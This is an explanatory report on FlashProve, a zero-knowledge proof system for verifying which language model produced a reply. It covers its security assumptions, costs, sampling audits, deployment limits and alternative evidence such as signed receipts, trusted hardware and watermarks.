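The prover has no formal proof of correctness, so people have to audit it by reading and testing its code. Customers who only want to know whether the statement is true don't need to read any of that code, because the soundness theorem covers every possible prover, including faulty or dishonest ones. No prover can make the verifier accept a false statement, except with negligible probability.

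A bug can make the prover produce invalid proofs for true statements, which damages completeness. An honest provider then looks suspicious unless it checks its own proofs first.

Secrecy is harder to protect, because a proof that leaks the weights can still be valid. In the earlier example of a zero-knowledge proximity test, the prover doubled the coefficients 3, 5, 4 and 2 and added a random mask, which gave 66, 22, 96 and 45. Suppose a bug makes the prover reuse that mask in its next proof, where the multiplier is 3. The new values are 69, 27, 3 and 47. Anyone who has both proofs can subtract the first set of values from the second modulo 97 and get 3, 5, 4 and 2. The verifier would accept both proofs, so the provider could leak its model for months without noticing.

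A bug in the offline phase could also commit the provider to the wrong numbers, for example by damaging one layer during the conversion to integers. Later proofs would still be sound, but they would be about the damaged model.

### Why quantum computers should not break the proofs

Many other zkSNARKs rely on elliptic curves. zkLLM, for example, gets its short proofs from an elliptic-curve commitment. A sufficiently large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to solve the mathematical problem these systems depend on for security, and then forge proofs.

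FlashProve avoids elliptic curves. Razzaq attributes Anthropic's claim of post-quantum security to FlashProve's use of hash functions to turn its interactive oracle proof into a real one. Shor's algorithm doesn't help against hash functions. The best known general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A forgery that takes 2^128 ordinary attempts might then take about 2^64 quantum steps. At a million steps per second, one machine would need about 585,000 years, and a hundred machines would finish only ten times sooner.

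Theoretical work also supports the claim. In 2019 Chiesa, one of FlashProve's developers, and two colleagues proved that hash-based proofs of this general type can resist quantum attackers if the hash function behaves like a random one. The exact level of security depends on each system's details, and a system with 128 bits of security against ordinary computers doesn't necessarily have 128 bits against quantum ones.

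The claim covers only the proof. A customer usually downloads the root over an encrypted connection, and many of these connections still depend on signatures that a quantum computer could forge. An attacker with such a computer could give the customer a false root without breaking FlashProve.

### Whom the customer has to trust

The table assumes that the customer wants to know whether the statement about the committed weights is true.

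| Party or component | Does the customer have to trust it? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Not for the statement, but for everything the statement leaves out | It may cut a reply short, favour some acceptable tokens over others, or misuse the prompt |
| GPU maker | No | A faulty or tampered chip can spoil proofs or leak the weights, but cannot make a false statement pass |
| Router | Not for the tokens, but for privacy and delivery | It can read the conversation and withhold proofs |
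| Source of the commitment | Yes | The customer gets valid proofs about the wrong model |
| Verifier code | Yes | It may accept a proof of a false statement |
| Lean | Only as evidence that the protocol and the reference verifier are sound | A bug may hide a mistake in a theorem, though the protocol could still be sound |
| Hash functions | Yes | A cheat could forge proofs or change the weights behind a commitment, and hidden values might leak |

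The GPU maker's row would look very different for a hardware certificate, where the customer has to trust the chip.

The C++ verifier is probably the weakest of the things a customer must trust, because it is new and Anthropic doesn't maintain it. BLAKE2b has had many years of scrutiny, and customers can compare the root they received with what others received.

The customer also has to trust the computer that runs the verifier. If a provider's website shows a green tick next to each reply, the provider's own server may have run the verifier, or it may have displayed the tick without checking anything. To avoid relying on the provider's word, the customer has to run the verifier themselves or have somebody they trust do so.

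## Estimating delay, hardware and cost

Nearly all the published figures for FlashProve come from one set of tests. Anthropic's team ran the prover on one H100 (an NVIDIA data-centre GPU) and 24 CPU cores, using full windows of 1,024 tokens. A provider with a different model, GPU or window length has to extrapolate from these results.

### How long a proof takes

Razzaq quotes speeds for three batch sizes from the performance guide in FlashProve's code repository. Dividing the number of tokens by the speed gives the times:

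| Requests in the batch | Window tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

孙 gives speeds of 17.6 and 110 tokens per second for batches of 1 and 24. These differ from the technical report's figures by about 1%, too little to matter for planning.

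A batch size of 24 is the best of the three on this GPU. A batch of 64 saves only another 10% of GPU time per request, makes everyone in the batch wait more than twice as long, and may not run reliably on an 80 GB card.

For batch sizes in between, a fair estimate is 52 seconds plus 7 seconds per request. This fits the first two rows and is about 6% too low for the third. A batch of 8 would then take about 108 seconds, or 13.5 seconds per request. The GPU probably spends most of the fixed 52 seconds loading and encoding the weights, which it has to do however short the windows are. Half-full windows would therefore probably take more than half as long as full ones.

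To estimate times for other models, Solberg converts the result into 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight per token. At that rate, a mixture of experts with 32 billion active weights would need about 18 seconds per full window, twice as long as Maverick. This is only a rough guide, because some of the work depends on the total number of weights rather than the number each token uses.

### What "110 tokens per second" counts

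The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt, so it isn't comparable to the speed at which a chatbot writes. In the main test, each window had one checked token, so a batch of 24 windows checked 24 tokens in 221 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

The whole-reply check does much better by this measure. The reported rate for that test is about 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the checked reply tokens. Since the proving time hardly changed, the replies must have filled roughly 36% of each window, or about 360 tokens. The rate is lower for shorter replies. With the 100-token reply to the 900-token prompt, a batch of 24 would check about 11 reply tokens per second.

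The strict check of that reply, with a separate proof for each token, would take about 15 minutes of GPU time even in full batches. The whole-reply check takes 9.2 seconds.

### How long the customer waits

The provider takes 221 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests. The customer then downloads 18.78 MB, which takes about 1.5 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and runs the verifier for about 20 seconds. The result is ready about four minutes after the batch starts. If the provider proves the request alone, rather than in a batch, the customer has the result in less than a minute and a half.

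The customer may also have to wait for the batch to fill. One H100 working in batches of 24 can process about 6.5 requests per minute. If 6 requests arrive each minute, a batch takes nearly four minutes to fill, so the first customer in the batch waits about seven and a half minutes for a proof.

With less traffic, the provider doesn't have to wait for a full batch. If 3 requests arrive per minute and the GPU takes whatever is in the queue each time it finishes, then by the rule above it would settle at about 4 requests and 80 seconds per batch. Customers would rarely wait much more than 160 seconds. Each request would use 20 seconds of GPU time instead of 9.2, but the GPU would otherwise be idle for part of the day.

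Verification takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec. Because the extra threads save only four seconds, a laptop with a reasonably fast processor shouldn't take much longer than a server. Someone with many proofs to check would do better to run a separate copy of the verifier on each thread. Checking 24 proofs this way might take 21 seconds if the copies don't slow each other down, compared with nearly seven minutes if all the threads worked on one proof at a time.

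### Memory, storage and money

FlashProve needs 290 GB of main memory, including 232 GB for the weights. A provider that wants to run a prover on each GPU of an eight-GPU server should therefore find out whether the provers can share one copy of the weights. Eight independent provers would need about 2.3 TB of main memory, but about 700 GB might be enough if they share the weights. The eight provers would also need 192 CPU cores to match the test.

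The commitment takes 39 minutes on the same machine, or about a seventh of a millisecond per request when spread over 16 million requests. Even a provider that changed its weights every week would use only 0.4% of one GPU's time on new commitments.

Each client downloads the commitment and its one-off proofs once. Razzaq and Pogorelec give the size as 6.5 MB, and 孙 gives it as 6.24 MB. Both figures are probably for the same files, because 6.24 binary megabytes (of 1,048,576 bytes each) are 6.54 million bytes.

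One proof is 18.78 MB, tens of thousands of times as large as the text of a 100-token reply. A million proofs take up about 18.8 TB, and making them in full batches takes about 2,560 GPU-hours, or 107 days on one H100. At an assumed price of $3 per hour for an H100 and its share of the server, the computing would cost about $7,700, or 0.8 cents per proof.

A provider can avoid most of the storage by keeping only its records and making proofs on request. A record of 1,024 tokens takes up a few kilobytes, so a million records fit in a few gigabytes.

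### An overhead of 72 or 94 times

Anthropic's team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They ran Maverick in vLLM on eight H100s in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. As 孙 explains, they compared the GPU time for proving 24 requests with the GPU time vLLM spent on the same requests' prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt before writing.

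Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as normal serving across runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song cites almost the same range, 71 to 93. The ratio grows with load because vLLM uses GPUs more efficiently when it processes many requests together. Dividing the 9.2 seconds of proving time per request by 72 and 94 gives about 0.13 seconds of normal GPU time per request across runs and 0.10 seconds at the heaviest load. The higher ratio is the better planning figure for a busy provider.

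These ratios don't apply directly to every service. In the main test, the proof covers only the first token after the prompt, so it is fair to compare it with prefill, the step in which the model reads the prompt. In a normal request, the model also writes the rest of the reply, one token at a time. If writing a 100-token reply took as much GPU time as reading the prompt, a proof of the whole reply would cost 36 to 47 times as much as the full request.

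Caching makes the overhead larger. Servers often store the results of processing text that many prompts share, such as a system prompt. If 600 tokens of a 900-token prompt come from the cache, the server processes only the other 300, but the proof still has to cover all 900.

Faster serving software also increases the overhead. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (doubleAI, 2026) reports three times vLLM's peak throughput on B200s, a newer type of GPU. If a provider's prefill were three times as fast as in Anthropic's test, the overhead would be 216 to 282 times. However, doubleAI measured complete answers from a DeepSeek model, so its result only suggests that vLLM can be much slower than the fastest option.

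Some large speed-ups are barely relevant to the comparison. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes a fourfold increase in the speed at which one user receives a reply, compared with an earlier result for the same model. Part of the gain comes from a small draft model that proposes tokens, which speeds up writing the reply but not prefill.

The comparison also leaves out the prover's CPU cores and main memory, and it sets an 8-bit model against one with 4-bit weights. A provider can avoid most of these problems by measuring the GPU time its own service spends on a typical request and dividing 9.2 seconds by the result.

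Critics mostly object to the size of the overhead. Song complains that proving every layer adds a lot of overhead, though FlashProve is the most efficient system of this kind that Song knows of. A commenter on X, whom 孙 cites, asks who would pay such a price. Neither disputes Anthropic's choice of baseline.

### The earlier proof of Maverick

Before FlashProve, an open-source system called VerInf had proved a computation by Maverick. Constantin reports, citing Anthropic, that this was the only earlier proof of a computation by that model. The VerInf figures below come from 孙.

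| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark | One H100 and 24 CPU cores |
| Proving time | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or 9.2 in a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

Yang describes FlashProve as 5,500 times faster than earlier methods. That is about right for tokens per second if FlashProve works in batches of 24. For a single request, which is closer to what VerInf did, FlashProve is about 900 times faster.

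Part of that factor comes from the hardware. A DGX Spark is a small desktop computer whose memory is roughly a tenth as fast as an H100's. If the H100 were ten times as fast at this job, the remaining improvement would be about 90-fold. FlashProve in its current form can't be run on a Spark to check this, because it needs more than the Spark's 128 GB of memory.

The improvement for the customer is easier to establish. Hardware doesn't affect proof size, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller. Verification is about 3,700 times faster on a similar number of processor cores. Few customers would download 93.6 GB to check one reply, so the smaller proof probably matters more in practice than the proving speed.

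### Proving only a sample

Proving every request would be too expensive for most providers, but they could prove a random sample. Proving 1% of requests still increases GPU time for prefill by 72% to 94%. To keep the extra GPU time below 5% under heavy load, a provider could prove only about 1 request in 1,900.

For a service with a million requests a day, proving 1% of them means generating 10,000 proofs. That would keep slightly more than one H100 busy around the clock, and the proofs would take up 188 GB per day.

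The chance of catching a cheating provider depends on how many replies a customer checks, and hardly at all on what percentage of all replies they make up. If a provider replaces a share σ of its replies with another model's and a customer checks k replies at random, the chance of checking at least one replaced reply is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With 10% of replies replaced and 44 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.9^44, or 99%. Song uses the same formula for random checks within a single computation.

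Catching rarer substitutions takes many more checks:

| Share of replies replaced | Checks for a 99% chance | GPU time for the proofs | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 7 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 1% | 459 | 70 minutes | 8.6 GB |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 12 hours | 86 GB |

The provider must commit to its replies before anyone chooses which ones to check. If it knew the choice in advance, it could run Maverick for those requests and Gemma 4 for the rest. A customer can prevent this by saving every reply and choosing afterwards.

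A regulator who hasn't seen the replies needs another way to make sure the provider can't change them later. The provider could hash each day's records into a Merkle tree and publish the root. The regulator would then pick random positions in the tree and ask for proofs of the records there. Customers could check that the provider hadn't altered or omitted their records by asking it to open them.

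The formula gives the chance of picking a replaced reply, but the customer detects the replacement only if that reply also fails the check. With the one-token check, many replaced replies would pass because both models start with the same word. If only 60% of the replaced replies failed, the customer would need 75 checks instead of 44 for a 99% chance of seeing a failure. Missing proofs have to count as failures, or the provider could withhold the ones it cannot make.

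An honest provider's replies also have to pass. At the mismatch rates from WikiText-2, an honest provider that served the floating-point model would fail three or four of the 44 checks on average, so 44 checks are enough only if the provider serves the integer model.

If all 44 checks pass under these conditions, the customer can be fairly confident that the provider replaced less than 10% of the replies. This applies only to the group of replies the sample was drawn from. A provider could replace every reply to one small customer, and a sample drawn from all its customers would probably miss it. Customers who worry about this can check for it by sampling their own requests.

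Random checks are also a poor defence against a single tampered reply. If the provider proves 1% of its requests, it has a 99% chance of missing the one reply that an attacker altered to make a coding agent delete a file. It makes more sense to prove a reply with such consequences individually, which takes 59 seconds of GPU time.

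## Deciding which deployments it can serve

A provider that can afford the proofs still has to check whether its service fits the prototype's limits.

| Limit of the prototype | What a deployment needs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's team tested one model, Llama 4 Maverick | Maverick, or engineers who can convert and test another model |
| A window holds at most 1,024 tokens | Short prompts and replies, counting the system prompt and any earlier conversation |
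| The proof is about the integer model | A service that runs the integer model, or a tolerance for failed checks |
| The strict check assumes greedy decoding | No random sampling, or the looser whole-reply check |
| The proof comes after the reply | A decision that can wait at least a minute or two |
| Anthropic does not maintain the code | Somebody to fix bugs and keep it up to date |

A company can deal with the first and last rows by hiring people. The window is harder to work around, and it rules out much of what people now use language models for.

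### Chat, agents and tools

A live chat soon outgrows the window because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. If each question has 50 tokens and each reply 200, four exchanges take up 1,000 tokens and the fifth question doesn't fit. With a 400-token system prompt, the provider can prove only the first two exchanges in full. The provider could make every turn provable by giving the model only as much recent text as fits, but then replies couldn't draw on what the customer said a few minutes earlier. The customer's program would also need the exact point where the provider cuts the text. In either case, the customer reads the reply long before the proof arrives, so in a chat the proof is mainly useful as evidence in a later dispute.

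FlashProve can't serve long agent sessions. A coding agent that has read a few files may have 40,000 tokens in its context, 39 times the limit. The provider can't split this context among 40 proofs, because the next token depends on all of it. Raising the limit 39-fold would mean proving about 1,500 times as many comparisons, because a standard design compares each token with every earlier one.

FlashProve could still cover one small step of an agent's work. For example, the agent might ask a second model whether a command is safe, and that model would read a 300-token description and answer "allow" or "block". If the answer is a single token, the one-token check covers all of it. Making, downloading and checking a proof takes about 80 seconds, which is acceptable before deleting a database but not before each of several hundred routine commands.

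When a model calls a tool, the customer needs to know that nobody has changed the command. The whole-reply check may be too loose, since it could accept two different file names in the same place. A strict check of a 12-token command requires 12 proofs, which would take about 136 seconds to make in one batch. The customer would have the result after roughly three minutes. The tool's operator should also sign whatever the tool sends back, because later proofs rely on that text without checking it.

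An offline audit avoids most of these problems. The auditor can choose short test prompts, ask for full batches and wait for days. An audit of real traffic is harder, because the provider can't prove the long requests. Those requests are also the most expensive to serve, so a cheating provider would save the most by replacing the replies that the auditor can't check.

### The proposed uses

Razzaq lists four uses Anthropic has in mind: tracing where a text came from, detecting tampered servers, enforcing the use of approved models, and confirming that hardware is doing inference. Constantin adds outside evaluators and customers of routing services as potential users.

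| Use | Who commits | Who verifies | When they need the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a routed model | The provider behind the router | The customer | Within days |
| Checking that the tested model is the served one | The laboratory, before the tests | The evaluator, then customers too | Within days |
| Showing that a model searched for bugs | The model's provider | Whoever relies on the search | Before the software's release |
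| Detecting a tampered server | The laboratory | Its security team or the customer | Before anyone acts on the reply |
| Enforcing the use of approved models | Each company | The regulator or an auditor | Within weeks |
| Confirming that chips do inference | Each company | The regulator or an auditor | Within weeks |

### A customer of a routing service

The prototype can already do this job for Maverick with short prompts, if the provider cooperates. The customer could tell the router to use only providers that offer proofs. A provider like the one that billed "Maverick" requests using Gemma 4's token counts would then have to stop cheating or lose the customer's business.

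If ten providers offer Maverick through the router, they will publish ten different roots even if they all use the same weights, because each draws its own random numbers. Someone independent of the router would therefore have to choose one conversion of Maverick and check each provider's root against it. The router would also have to pass on the proofs and show the customer any text it adds to the prompt.

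Constantin mentions distilled models as something customers could check for. These may be the hardest substitutes to detect with the whole-reply check, because more of their tokens will pass. A customer who suspects a distilled model should ask for strict checks at random positions.

### An outside evaluator

Pogorelec describes the evaluator's problem as the reverse of the customer's. The evaluator knows which model it tested but not whether customers get the same one. Proofs collected during the tests tie the scores to a root. Someone then has to keep checking that ordinary customers receive replies proved under that root. The evaluator can do this itself through an account that the laboratory doesn't recognize as the evaluator's.

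This works today for short questions with short answers, but many tests of advanced models have the model work as an agent for hours, which takes far more than 1,024 tokens.

The proofs also don't cover everything customers use. A provider may put a filter in front of the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the provider switched the filter on for the evaluation and off afterwards, the proofs would still be valid, since the filter isn't part of the committed model. The evaluator would need to test the filter separately and repeat those tests after the release.

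Evaluators may also want to keep their test questions secret, especially if the questions contain classified information. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined on audits in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditor doesn't share its tests. FlashProve lets the developer keep its model secret, but it doesn't hide the auditor's tests, because the provider has to read the questions to run the model and make the proofs.

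### A developer who searched for bugs

A software developer may claim that a leading AI model examined some code and found no vulnerabilities. A chat log is weak evidence because anybody can edit one. According to 孙, Anthropic suggests that a provider could prove that a model searched and found nothing, for example by showing that a certain model used at least a million tokens examining a patch without finding a flaw.

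One H100 would take about seven hours to produce proofs for a million reply tokens at the speed reported for the whole-reply check. At about 360 reply tokens per window, the tokens would fill about 2,800 windows, and their proofs would take up 52 GB. Each window would have room for only about 660 tokens of code and instructions, so the model could examine short functions but not a bug that depends on several files.

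The developer could also run 3,000 searches, find a serious flaw in the code with one of them, and submit proofs only for the others. To prevent this, the person relying on the search should choose the prompts and require a result for each. With greedy decoding, the prompts must also differ, because the same prompt always produces the same reply. A million tokens from a weak model, or from a prompt that discourages careful work, would show little about the code.

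### A laboratory checking its own servers

A laboratory that suspects an attacker is on its servers can check its own replies without a zero-knowledge proof, because it has the weights. It can run the same requests again on a machine it trusts, which takes a small fraction of the computation that a proof needs. Roy Rinberg, one of FlashProve's developers, presented a prototype for this kind of check at the AViD workshop in May 2026. A proof is worth the extra computation when the person checking shouldn't have the weights, such as a customer or a security team that the laboratory doesn't want to trust with another copy.

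The prover works from a record of the request, and the attacker may control the server that writes that record. The server could then log the genuine reply but send the customer a harmful one, and the laboratory would have a valid proof of text that nobody received. The customer's program should therefore compare the proved text with the reply it got. To detect the tampering without relying on the customer, the laboratory has to record replies where the server can't alter them, such as on a separate machine that all outgoing traffic passes through.

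The looser criterion lets an attacker hide secrets in replies. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 20 positions in a reply, an attacker can encode 20 bits by choosing between them, and the reply will still pass. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into 13 replies. Copying Maverick's 232 GB of weights this way would take about 93 billion replies, so the keys are at much greater risk than the weights. Strictly checking every token from an integer model with greedy decoding would close this channel.

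The prototype can detect tampering in short replies after they have been sent. To block a harmful reply before it reaches anyone, the laboratory would have to delay replies by at least a minute, which few customers would accept except for a handful of high-risk actions.

### A regulator with a list of approved models

A regulator could sample a company's records and ask for a proof of each sampled reply under an approved root. The prototype supports this for models and requests within its limits. The regulator must also be allowed to read the conversations it checks, so a company whose customers' conversations are confidential would need the customers' consent or a law that permits the audit.

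Valid proofs show that approved models could have produced the sampled replies. To enforce a rule that the company serves *only* approved models, the regulator also needs complete records. A company that kept one group of customers out of its records could serve them any model. Customers can help by checking that the records include their own requests, but a customer who knowingly uses an unapproved model has no reason to report it. If the company uses an unapproved model only internally, there are no outside customers to check the records.

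### Accounting for a whole data centre

The hardest use is confirming that a company's chips are doing inference and not training a stronger model. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs. The company hands over its records of requests, every sampled proof is valid, and the regulator estimates that serving those requests would take 6,000 GPUs. The regulator still can't tell from the proofs whether the other 4,000 are idle or training a new model.

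Even the estimate of 6,000 is uncertain, because it depends on how fast the company's software is. If the software runs three times as fast as the regulator assumed, the company needs only 2,000 GPUs for its customers and has 8,000 left for something else. The company might also do some of the inference in another building, since a proof doesn't identify the machine that did the work.

Proving every request would not solve this, because the regulator would learn only that the recorded inference was genuine, and nothing about the remaining chips. It would also require an impractical number of GPUs. Proofs take 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, so proving 6,000 GPUs' worth of inference would keep 432,000 to 564,000 GPUs busy.

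The line between inference and training is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to practice problems, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, so a company could prove every answer under an approved root while using them to train a successor.

To account for all 10,000 GPUs, the regulator has to know how many are serving customers, how many are doing declared training and how many are idle, and then see whether anything is left over. Inference proofs help with only the first number. *AViD Workshop 2026* covers several techniques that could help with the rest:

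- Complete logs. Anjay Friedman of RAND, a policy research institute, discussed how to record all of a model's inputs and outputs securely, so that an inspector can later choose some and recompute them.
- Power measurements. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp of MATS, a research training programme, described early work on using a chip's power consumption to tell roughly what kind of job it is running. The readings are imprecise, but this also means they reveal fewer trade secrets.
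- Memory tests. Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed having chips prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it.
- Proofs about training. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation a training run used.

A memory test might work by filling a GPU's unused memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at unpredictable times. If the GPU must answer faster than it could fetch the data from elsewhere, it has to keep the data in memory, which leaves no room for a hidden training run. Training usually needs far more memory than serving. For a model of Maverick's size, a common training method that takes about 16 bytes per weight needs 6.4 TB, or all the memory of 80 H100s, while the 4-bit copy for serving takes 232 GB.

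Proofs about training would need to have a much lower overhead than FlashProve's. At an overhead of 72 times, proving a one-month training run would take six years on the same GPUs. Such a proof would also cover only the run that the company declared.

Power meters and memory tests are probably the more useful additions, because they can reveal work that the company hasn't declared. The workshop's organizers expect a regulator facing a hostile state to need measurements from outside, since reports from the state's own chips might not be trustworthy. None of these methods covers a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about. To find one, the regulator would need chip sales records, electricity data and inspectors.

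### The proposals to pace AI development

Constantin connects FlashProve with a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier", or control how fast the most advanced AI develops. Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors, and pacing itself.

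FlashProve fits the second principle best, because it can connect an audited model to the replies customers get. It would do much less for a speed limit, which depends on training and on how companies use their models internally. An evaluator inside the company could look at the list of jobs running on its GPUs. The evaluator could also compute the root from the actual weights, so having one would work well alongside FlashProve.

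No law yet sets a standard for such proofs. In October 2026, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### Has anyone adopted it?

No provider appears to have announced a service with FlashProve proofs by early December 2026, a month after the release. That includes Anthropic, which publicly committed only to building a prototype.

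A provider of open models may be the most likely first adopter. It competes with others that sell the same model, so evidence of honesty could win it customers, and it has no secret weights to lose if the software has a bug. A laboratory with closed models would benefit more from the zero-knowledge property but would risk more by relying on unmaintained code. Faster proofs could change this, and at the AViD workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois discussed recent speed-ups that make real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

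### A decision procedure

Someone considering FlashProve can go through these questions in order:

1. Is the claim about particular replies? If it contains "all", "only" or "never", proofs will not be enough without evidence that the records are complete.
2. Do the full input and the text to be checked fit into 1,024 tokens, and may the verifier read all of it?
3. Can the decision wait for the proof? Allow about 80 seconds for a single proof and at least four minutes for a batch of 24.
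4. Does a tested integer version of the model exist, and does the provider serve it with greedy decoding? If the provider serves a different version or samples at random, both sides need to agree on a cut-off and a permitted failure rate.
5. Will the provider publish a commitment and make proofs, and will somebody maintain the software?

The customer with the 900-token prompt wants to know whether Maverick wrote one particular 100-token reply. The prompt and reply take up 1,000 tokens, which leaves 24 for formatting markers and any system prompt. A customer who is only checking on a router can wait for the proof. Maverick has a tested integer version, but the customer would have to ask the provider to serve it with greedy decoding. The plan fails for now on the fifth question, because the customer first has to find a provider willing to make the proofs.

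## Choosing between FlashProve and other evidence of model identity

A customer who can't get a FlashProve proof, or doesn't need one that strong, can use other evidence that costs much less. But the customer must then either trust someone else or have something most customers lack, usually the model's weights.

### Signed receipts and logs

A signed receipt is a short record of the request, the reply, the model name and the time, with the provider's digital signature. Anyone with the provider's public key can check it in well under a millisecond, without the model's weights. A common type of signature adds 64 bytes.

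The provider can sign a receipt with a false model name, so the customer still has to trust the provider. But the provider can't later deny having made the claim. If the receipt names Maverick and the bill shows Gemma 4's token counts, the customer has a signed statement to use in a dispute.

Many companies' only evidence is an unsigned log of requests. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article on an Italian IT company's website, describes this log as the level of proof available in production. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, logging is off until the customer turns it on. Each record then holds up to 100 KB of the input and output, and longer text is stored separately. Such a log shows that a request took place, but not which weights produced the output.

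### Trusted hardware

With trusted hardware, a chip vouches for the software on the server. A typical check goes like this:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software, from the firmware to the program that runs the model.
2. That program hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The client sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's key and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
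5. It then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.

Companies mostly use this to keep secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. According to noze, a separate server in that scheme releases the decryption keys only if the hashes match. The same hashes can show which model is running if the program includes the weights in them and someone has linked the expected hash to a model's name.

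The client doesn't need the weights, and the method works for many jobs that FlashProve can't do. It can cover a 40,000-token agent session, a hidden system prompt and random sampling, and it applies to the floating-point model that customers use. The client also gets the evidence before the reply. The overhead is usually a few per cent for a large model, mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU.

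But the customer has to trust both the chip maker and the chip's ability to resist tampering by its owner. According to noze, NVIDIA's own document on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the scope of its protection. That is a serious gap if the customer suspects the provider, which can open the server at any time.

Song also objects that the method depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The objection seems too strong for TPUs, because Google has described a protected TPU platform for its Private AI Compute service. However, Google is then both the provider and the company vouching for the chip.

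### Running the request again

Anyone with the model's weights can check a reply by running the same request through the model. For the 900-token prompt and its 100-token reply, the checker can process the stored text in one pass, as a FlashProve prover does. Based on Anthropic's figures for normal serving, this takes roughly a tenth of a second of GPU time, compared with 9.2 seconds for a proof in a full batch. However, the checker needs enough memory for the whole model, while a FlashProve customer can check a proof on a laptop.

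A checker that knows the random seed can still check randomly sampled replies. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the seed gives a number between 0 and 1 that picks one of them. On the checker's GPU, rounding might shift the first probability to 60.1%. The two machines would then choose different tokens only if the number fell between 0.600 and 0.601. A reply from the claimed model therefore matches at almost every position, while a reply from another model soon differs. DiFR, a 2025 method, compares replies with a trusted copy's choices in this way.

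Song points out that such methods need the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights and often lack the other two. A laboratory can still use these methods on its own servers, and an auditor can use them on open models. Customers who don't run the check themselves have to trust whoever does.

Refereed delegation reduces the work for the person who settles a dispute. Suppose two providers run the same request and get different results. A referee asks each for a hash of its state halfway through. If the hashes differ, the first disagreement is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. By repeating this about 30 times, the referee can narrow a billion steps to one and recompute only that step. As Solberg notes, this requires a deterministic computation and an honest party with the weights. It doesn't suit a closed model that only one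 company can run.

Another approach builds on private inference, in which the provider computes on a prompt it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows how to add verification to such a system using only a few extra tokens. However, the provider must first offer private inference, which can itself require a lot of computation.

### Activation fingerprints

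A checker can learn more from the numbers inside the model (its activations) than from the tokens alone. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact fingerprint of these numbers, developed at Prime Intellect, which runs AI work on computers belonging to many different people. The provider records the largest activations as the model writes. The checker later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations.

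Suppose four activations are 8.1, −0.2, 5.9 and 0.3. A fingerprint that keeps the two largest values records 8.1 in position one and 5.9 in position three. Running the same model on another type of GPU might give 8.0 and 6.0 in those positions, which is close enough to match. A different model would probably have its largest values in other positions.

The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 100-token reply needs about 1 KB. Checking can be up to 100 times as fast as the original inference, because the checker only has to read the finished text.

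The checker needs the weights and the prompt, and has to choose how large a difference to allow. The resulting evidence is statistical. A fingerprint also does not show that the model chose the tokens, because a provider could have a small model write the reply and then run the real model over it to get genuine activations. The checker should therefore test the tokens as well.

### Watermarks and provenance metadata

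A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds while choosing tokens. In a simple version, the provider uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, differently at each position, and slightly favours tokens from one half. In 100 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 50 would come from the favoured halves, and the chance of 70 or more is about 1 in 25,000.

Anyone with the key can test for a watermark with almost no compute and without the model's weights. But a provider can put the same watermark on text from Maverick and from Gemma 4, so the watermark identifies the model only if the provider honestly uses a separate key for each. Rewording can remove the watermark, and the watermark is weak in short replies and in text such as code, where often only one token fits.

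Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file, for example to show which program created an image. As with a receipt, the signer can lie. The record is also easy to lose, since copying a paragraph from a web page leaves it behind. Both methods are better suited to finding out whether AI produced something than which model did.

### Sable: whole replies from open models

None of these less computationally demanding methods lets an outsider check a closed model without trusting the provider, the chip maker or an auditor. Cryptographic proofs do, and they have become much faster. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still reported that the best proofs required thousands of times as much computation as normal inference.

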